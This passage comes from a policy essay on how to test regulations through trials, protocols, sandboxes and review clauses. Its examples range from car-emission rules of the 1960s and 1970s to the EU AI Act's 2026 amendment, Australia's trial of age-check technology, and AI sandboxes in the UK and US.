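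California's 1960 law made emission controls mandatory only once the state had certified two devices. The mandate still depended on feasibility, but any company could demonstrate it. Kennedy and Weekes report in *Control of Automobile Emissions* that the state attorney general thought the two-device requirement was meant to encourage research as well as keep prices down. Opponents of the requirement replied that if the Salk polio vaccine had had to wait for a competitor, many more children would have been crippled. The legislature later accepted a single device if it was cheap and durable and its owner licensed it to others.

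California approved four devices, and controls became mandatory for cars sold there from 1966. The applicants listed in Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* were parts and chemical manufacturers, not carmakers, and they stood to profit if the rule took effect.

The usual reply to the critics is that only the companies have the systems and the knowledge, and this reply has considerable merit. Vehicle manufacturers had run 384 of the 500 cars in the 1972 data. Nobody outside Google could have run Gemini in an enclave without Google's help. Without the companies, a trial would often test only a toy system.

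But a single company may not have the knowledge either. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the settlement of the 1969 case barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so no one knew how far the technology had come. The EPA found out by holding hearings and demanding documents. It could also consider how each witness's interests might affect their testimony. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings about production, but two catalyst suppliers gave similar warnings even though they would lose sales from a delay.

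The reply therefore supports making companies take part, but not letting them choose the questions, the interpretation of the rule or the definition of failure. Governments have interests too. A ministry that has spent two years on a sandbox would like to announce a success, and an agency defending its own rule may be slow to publish a failure.

### Protocols, testers and affected people

Organisers can publish the protocol before the trial starts. It should state how they interpret the rule, who pays, how much work each participant will do and which results will count as failure. If the carmakers had agreed in advance that a cracked catalyst fails only if emissions exceed a set level, most of the dispute over failure rates would not have arisen.

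The EPA learned in court why it should publish its method before making a decision. In 1972 it published the method only afterward, and Judge Leventhal complained that the judges' work was much harder because the companies had not had a chance to challenge it. In March 1973 the agency sent the manufacturers a proposed method, met their engineers eight days later and received written criticism the following week. It then dropped or changed many of the disputed features. The whole exchange took about a month, so a tight timetable is a weak reason to keep a protocol secret.

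Independent testers can repeat a trial. *Minimum Viable Ethics* argues that academic researchers and outside auditors can do much of what companies' own ethics teams do if they have enough access to data and models. Independence also depends on who pays the tester. Under New York's Local Law 144, employers choose and pay their auditors. An authority could instead choose the tester and bill the company.

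The people a rule is meant to protect notice failures that neither companies nor testers look for. An engineer can confirm that a rejection letter names the right factor, but only applicants can tell the organisers that they do not understand the letter or that it arrives after they have stopped looking. They need to be paid for their time, as company staff are, and to have a say in what counts as success. If they join only at the end, the protocol will have left out their questions.

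### Following a rule and achieving its aim

The limits on car emissions also show how a rule can fall short even when companies follow it. The aim was clean air, but the limits applied per mile and per car. *Milestones* records that American sales of light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles, rose from 2.2 million in 1980 to 8.2 million in 1999. Light trucks had looser limits than passenger cars, and their total emissions grew even though manufacturers complied.

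A strict rule can even work against its aim. Leventhal warned that if the 1975 cars drove badly and cost more, people might keep their old ones. Suppose every buyer would otherwise replace a car without controls, emitting 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and everyone drives the same distance. If a share *f* of buyers postpones the purchase because of the original limit of 0.41 grams, average emissions are

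0.41 × (1 − *f*) + 8.7 × *f*.

If nobody postponed under the 1974 limit of 3.0 grams, the average would be 3.0 grams. The stricter rule does worse than that only if *f* exceeds 31%, which seems unlikely. It does worse than the interim limit of 1.5 grams once *f* passes 13%. Moving from the interim limit to the stricter rule carried most of the risk, and no test on a prototype car could have measured that risk because it depended on what buyers did.

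Some effects are better than planned. The EPA required unleaded petrol mainly to protect catalytic converters. According to Carlson, lead in Los Angeles air has since fallen to about a fiftieth of its 1970s level.

A trial with real applicants also needs a comparison group to measure whether a rule achieves its aim. The retail chain could send explanations to a random half of its rejected applicants and count how many in each half get the decision changed. If the explanations raised that share from 2% to 3%, the chain would need about 3,900 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 300 rejections a day, enrolling them would take 26 days, and the chain would then have to wait for the appeals. Even a clear result would only show what happens when one employer sends explanations. If all employers had to send them, some would probably adopt standard wording that gives applicants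 little to challenge.

Each kind of trial supports some of these inferences better than others.

| Kind of trial | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | That software can do what the text demands and, if two independent teams agree, that the tested parts of the text are clear | That companies will use the software honestly, or what they do out of sight |
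| Compliance tool | That a programmer can turn the rule into checks under a stated reading, and how much the checks slow a system down | That the authority shares the reading |
| Policy prototyping | Which words confuse the companies a draft would bind | That a duty is impossible or too expensive, unless participants did the work and had a reason to try hard |
| Regulatory sandbox | How one authority applies the rule to one product, and whether that company can comply with help | That companies without help can comply |
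| Government trial | How well a technique performs under known conditions | How it performs at full scale or against people who want to defeat it |
| End-to-end test | Whether the result reaches the person it is meant for | Whether that person is better off |

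## Making trials a regular part of rule-making

The EPA had to examine the carmakers' test results because the Clean Air Act made its decision depend on them, but EU lawmakers did not have to read Open Loop's report on the draft AI Act. Trials would influence rules more reliably if they were a set step in the law-making procedure. Findings are easiest to use before adoption, when drafters can change the text without amending a law, but later trials can test the final text, often with real products.

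### Before adoption

Some governments already check whether a draft is practical, but mostly on paper. Since 2018 Danish ministries have had to write bills that public IT systems can administer, and Germany introduced a similar check for federal bills in 2023. For most major proposals, the European Commission publishes an impact assessment that compares options and estimates costs. None of these procedures requires anyone to try complying with the draft.

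In 2021 the Commission estimated that the AI Act would cost a company €10,000 at most. According to a March 2026 European Parliament briefing, the Commission later conceded that several of its cost estimates might be too low. At €60 an hour, €10,000 pays for about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work. Five small firms could have tested the estimate by each writing the required documents for one product and recording their hours.

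The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the 2026 amendment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines call for one whenever it has a choice between policy options, and it had a choice over the new start dates.

A legislature could also borrow the IETF's old requirement of two independent implementations. Two teams, each with a lawyer and an engineer, would work from the draft alone and sort the same 100 products into high-risk and not high-risk. Suppose each team calls 30 products high-risk and they agree on 70 of the 100. Two teams that each picked 30 products at random would agree on about 58, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. The teams therefore reached only 12 of the 42 agreements possible beyond chance, or 29%. The drafter could then use the 30 disputed products to look for phrases in the draft that the teams had read differently.

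Unlike the IETF, a parliament should not automatically drop any requirement that lacks two implementations, because companies could then escape a duty by not building what it requires. Parliament could instead publish the disagreements alongside the bill and require the sponsor to change the wording or explain why it should stay.

### Australia's age-check trial

Australia's government budgeted A$6.5 million for a trial of the technology on which a planned rule depended. It wanted to know whether websites could establish a user's age without collecting too much personal data. It hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British firm that tests and certifies age checks, whose *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) reports the results for 48 providers. Some of their products check a date of birth against an official record, while others estimate age from a face or infer it from existing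 information about the user.

According to its website, the Age Assurance Technology Trial covered more than 60 technologies, using methods that included laboratory tests, interviews, trials in schools and mystery shoppers. The testers assessed accuracy, privacy, bias and resistance to cheating, among other criteria. They also compared each provider's written description of its product with what the product could do, and rated the product's maturity on a scale that ends at 9. The descriptions fairly represented products rated 7 or higher. Of the 29 providers that verified age from records, 21 reached level 8 or 9, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*.

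The headline finding was that age checks can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively", but the design supports a narrower claim. The testers wanted to know whether the technology works in general, so they tested only a sample of the products that estimate age and did not evaluate every vendor in the same way. The results can show that a working product exists, but a social network still has to find out whether the one it buys works for its own users.

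The trial can supply error rates, but it also left policymakers to decide which rates are acceptable, and so whether it is worse to admit children who are too young or to turn away people who are old enough. Suppose the minimum age is 16, and a product's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years. If the network admits everyone who appears to be at least 16, it lets in 16% of children who have just turned 14 and rejects 31% of people who have just turned 17. If it instead asks everyone who appears younger than 18 for a document, 2% of the 14-year-olds get in without one, but 69% of the 17-year-olds have to produce one.

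It found that some providers were building tools to let regulators or police retrace how a person had proved their age, although nobody had asked them to. The Age Check Certification Scheme attributes this to a lack of guidance and warns that it could lead firms to keep more data than necessary. A drafter could remove the need to guess by specifying which records to keep and for how long.

The trial's results came too late to influence the law. Parliament voted in November 2024 to require social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The government published the report on 31 August 2025, little more than three months before the law took effect on 10 December, according to Dundas Lawyers. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reported that, as late as June 2025, the organisers said decisions about "whether and how" to require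 age checks remained with government and Parliament, but Parliament had already settled whether to require them for social media. The trial could still help the regulator write guidance and help companies choose a product.

This order of events gave the government a strong interest in a favourable result. The firm that ran the trial also makes its money from certifying age checks, and one of the 12 findings was that existing standards provide a strong basis for certification. The full report discusses the trial's limits more openly than the publicity did. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* describes the technology as effective in protecting young Australians from explicit content, but the trial measured how products performed, not what children went on to see.

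*Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, calls the trial's headline finding aspirational and points to significant gaps and margins of error. It also reports that a member of the trial's advisory board resigned in August 2025 over the preliminary findings. A government that wants a trial to inform a law could avoid much of this suspicion by holding the vote after the results are in.

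### Between adoption and application

The period before a law takes effect is a good time for trials, because the text is final and authorities cannot yet fine anyone. Under the AI Act, standards bodies were also supposed to write the technical details during this period. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. No harmonised standard was available in August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. The first, on quality management, followed in October, and the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models.

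In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the countdown would have begun only when the Commission decided that companies had adequate support, not when a standard was published. That support could also have included official guidance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected the mechanism and chose fixed dates.

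| | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 12 months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Start dates if the decision had come on 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 and 1 February 2028 | Unchanged |
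| Start dates if no decision had come | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Unchanged |

SMEunited, which represents small firms, supported the link because such firms need standards and guidance before the rules bind them. The argument against it was that companies could not predict when their duties would start. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the Commission's version as a moving target, since a company could have learned only six months ahead that its duties were about to start. The committees' members wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for the two dates that legislators adopted.

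Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started before the fixed dates but not after them. The fixed dates therefore favour companies over job applicants and others whom the rules protect. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. Without a final deadline, that would have let the standards writers, many of whom work for companies the Act binds, decide when the rules took effect.

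Fixed dates do not solve the original problem, because the standards could be late again. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union asks the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but the dates stay the same if it does not. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. If it takes until then, providers of Annex III systems would have three months to use the guidance, half the time the Commission's own proposal would have given them.

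Neither version required anyone to show that the support worked. A standard can be available but confuse the people who have to follow it. The Commission could still ask a few firms to apply each draft standard to a real product and publish the passages where they got stuck.

### After the rule applies

An experimentation clause lets an authority suspend part of a law for a limited test. Hamburg used the one in Germany's Passenger Transport Act to admit MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary whose minibuses pool passengers travelling in similar directions. The service fitted neither the rules for buses nor those for taxis. In 2021 Germany's legislature permanently added such pooled services to the law. France's constitution has allowed laws to contain experimental provisions, limited in purpose and time, since 2003.

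Legislators can also give the rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This forces them to look at the evidence, but it gives opponents a second chance to defeat the rule and gives companies a reason to put off spending on compliance. A review clause is milder, because the rule continues whatever the review finds. The AI Act relies on reviews, and its 2024 text requires the Commission to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, so the first evaluation will have at most a year of evidence about them.

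Sandboxes are supposed to supply some of that evidence. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that under Article 57(16) national authorities must report the lessons of their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. They must send these annual reports to the AI Office and the member states' AI Board, and publish at least a summary. The Commission has to take the reports into account "where appropriate". If a sandbox opens on the deadline of 2 August 2027, its first report will be due a year later, eight months after the Annex III rules start. Its lessons could improve guidance or a later amendment, but they would come too late for the first months of enforcement.

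CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and member companies, warns in *Learning from Practice* (2025) that exit reports have little value if nobody shares the lessons or works them into regulatory practice. It wants the AI Office to run a central collection. CybeRights (2026), a policy note on AI sandboxes, similarly argues that sandboxes will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities design them for learning. The European Blockchain Sandbox is a modest precedent. It held 20 dialogues a year between innovators and regulators from 2023 to 2026, and its organisers then published best-practice reports (Leaders League, *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice*).

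In December 2026, member states agreed on the Council Recommendation for fields without EU sandbox rules. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), sandboxes should also show authorities how rules may need to be reviewed. The recommendation covers who may take part, who is liable and how a product leaves the sandbox. The Brussels Times reported that it also asks for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

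The recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on what national governments do with it. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless sees the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That would require comparing results across countries, but the joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes that would make the results comparable has yet to be written. Separate sector rules for sandboxes are also spreading. The sandbox provisions of the EU's pharmaceutical reform are among the first due to apply, and Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises small biotech firms to base their sandbox applications on a regulatory problem rather than a business complaint.

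### British and American sandboxes

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Selected companies could test AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport while regulators temporarily changed or switched off particular requirements. The government promised to keep core protections, including consumer rights and safety, and asked whether it should be able to make successful changes permanent. A month earlier, US Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply through the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations. Utah and Texas have already passed laws creating their own sandboxes.

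| Scheme | What happens to the existing rule | Duration | How the results could change the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | It stays in force, but a participant that follows guidance in good faith faces no AI Act fines | Set in each plan | Annual reports, with recommendations where relevant |
| UK AI Growth Lab (2025 proposal) | Regulators relax or suspend it | Limited | Ministers might make a change permanent |
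| US SANDBOX Act (2025 bill) | Agencies waive or modify it | Two years, renewable up to ten | Congress receives a list of waived rules to consider changing |
| Texas | The state waives certain rules and does not punish breaches of them | Up to 36 months | Reports to the legislature |
| Utah | The state agrees to lower penalties or allow time to correct a breach | 12 months, with one extension | The state's AI office advises the legislature |

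Only the EU scheme is mainly about how to comply with a rule. The British and federal American proposals would relax rules, which tests whether people are worse off without them. A company with a waiver has no reason to find out how it could have met the requirement. A waiver can still produce good evidence if someone counts the harm and compares it with the harm at firms that still have to follow the rule. Without that comparison, two years with little harm might mean that the rule was unnecessary, or that the company was careful because officials were watching.

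Relaxing rules for a trial can also lead to new rules. Utah's AI office made one of its first agreements with the maker of a mental-health chatbot for teenagers and also studied such products more widely. In 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their makers may do with users' data.

### Who would run the trials

Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency that did not answer a waiver request in time would count as having no objection. An understaffed agency could therefore suspend its own rules by missing the deadline.

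The EU is also short of staff. In August 2026 it gained powers to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models and to evaluate the models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a trial of one duty took one person-year, ten trials a year would use more than a quarter of the unit. The amendment's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office but leaves funding to the budget procedure.

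Standards institutes have engineers and experience in writing precise requirements. However, European standards committees consist largely of people paid by other organisations, and the AI committees could not finish their own texts on time. Universities are more independent, and COMPL-AI and the two Redis studies show that small academic teams can turn a law into working tests. But research projects end when their grants run out, and academics gain little from repeating someone else's published trial. A regulator's own laboratory would last longer, and its staff would know how the regulator interprets the rule, though they might be reluctant to report that their employer's rule doesn't work.

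These weaknesses suggest splitting the work. The regulator would explain how it interprets the draft and answer questions, a university or public laboratory would build the prototype, and the standards body would receive a list of the passages that caused problems. The EU already pays for facilities that test AI in healthcare, manufacturing, farming and cities, and these could provide equipment and test sites.

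Many questions do not need a trial. CIPL notes that the UK's data protection regulator answers novel questions from innovators within 15 working days, at much lower cost than a sandbox project. An authority could reserve its engineers for testing duties whose feasibility cannot be judged on paper, such as explaining why a language model rejected a job applicant.

### The price of trials and the price of amendments

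Trials take time, and a delay leaves people without the protection the rule would give them. Opponents could also ask for one more trial whenever a vote approached. A legislature can limit both problems by setting an end date before the trial starts and voting after that date whatever the state of the results. Open Loop's 2022 trial took three weeks, while the postponement of the Annex III rules lasts 16 months. However, a trial of the Act's text would not have produced the missing standards.

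Amending a law later is also slow. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. For eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that legislators intended to move. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary, which others avoided by correctly betting on a delay.

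Reopening a law also opens the parts that worked to change. Providers that judge a listed system not to be high-risk must enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty, but consumer groups, data protection authorities and doctors objected, and legislators kept it in a simpler form. Drafters who fix an unclear definition before adoption do not have to defend the rest of the text again.

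The Commission estimated that its amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The largest share, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy. The real saving is probably smaller, because legislators kept a weaker duty. If a trial before adoption had cost €5 million and had a one-in-four chance of removing a quarter of the literacy burden for one year, the expected saving would have been about €14 million. With a one-in-ten chance of removing a tenth of the burden, it would have been €2.2 million, less than the trial cost. Trials therefore make most sense for duties that bind many companies and for wording that drafters already suspect is unclear.

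This calculation assumes that people learn the results. Companies have reasons to keep a failed trial private, and CIPL found that they fear enforcement, bad publicity and the loss of commercial secrets. Selective reporting can badly distort the evidence, as it has in medicine. Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator against what journals had published about them. The regulator had judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared to be positive.

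Medical journals and regulators require researchers to register a trial before it starts, so that others can see when a result is missing. An authority could do the same for trials of rules by making registration a condition of taking part and publishing the outcome for each duty, without necessarily naming the company. A drafter who found eight registered trials of a duty and only three results would at least know to ask about the other five.
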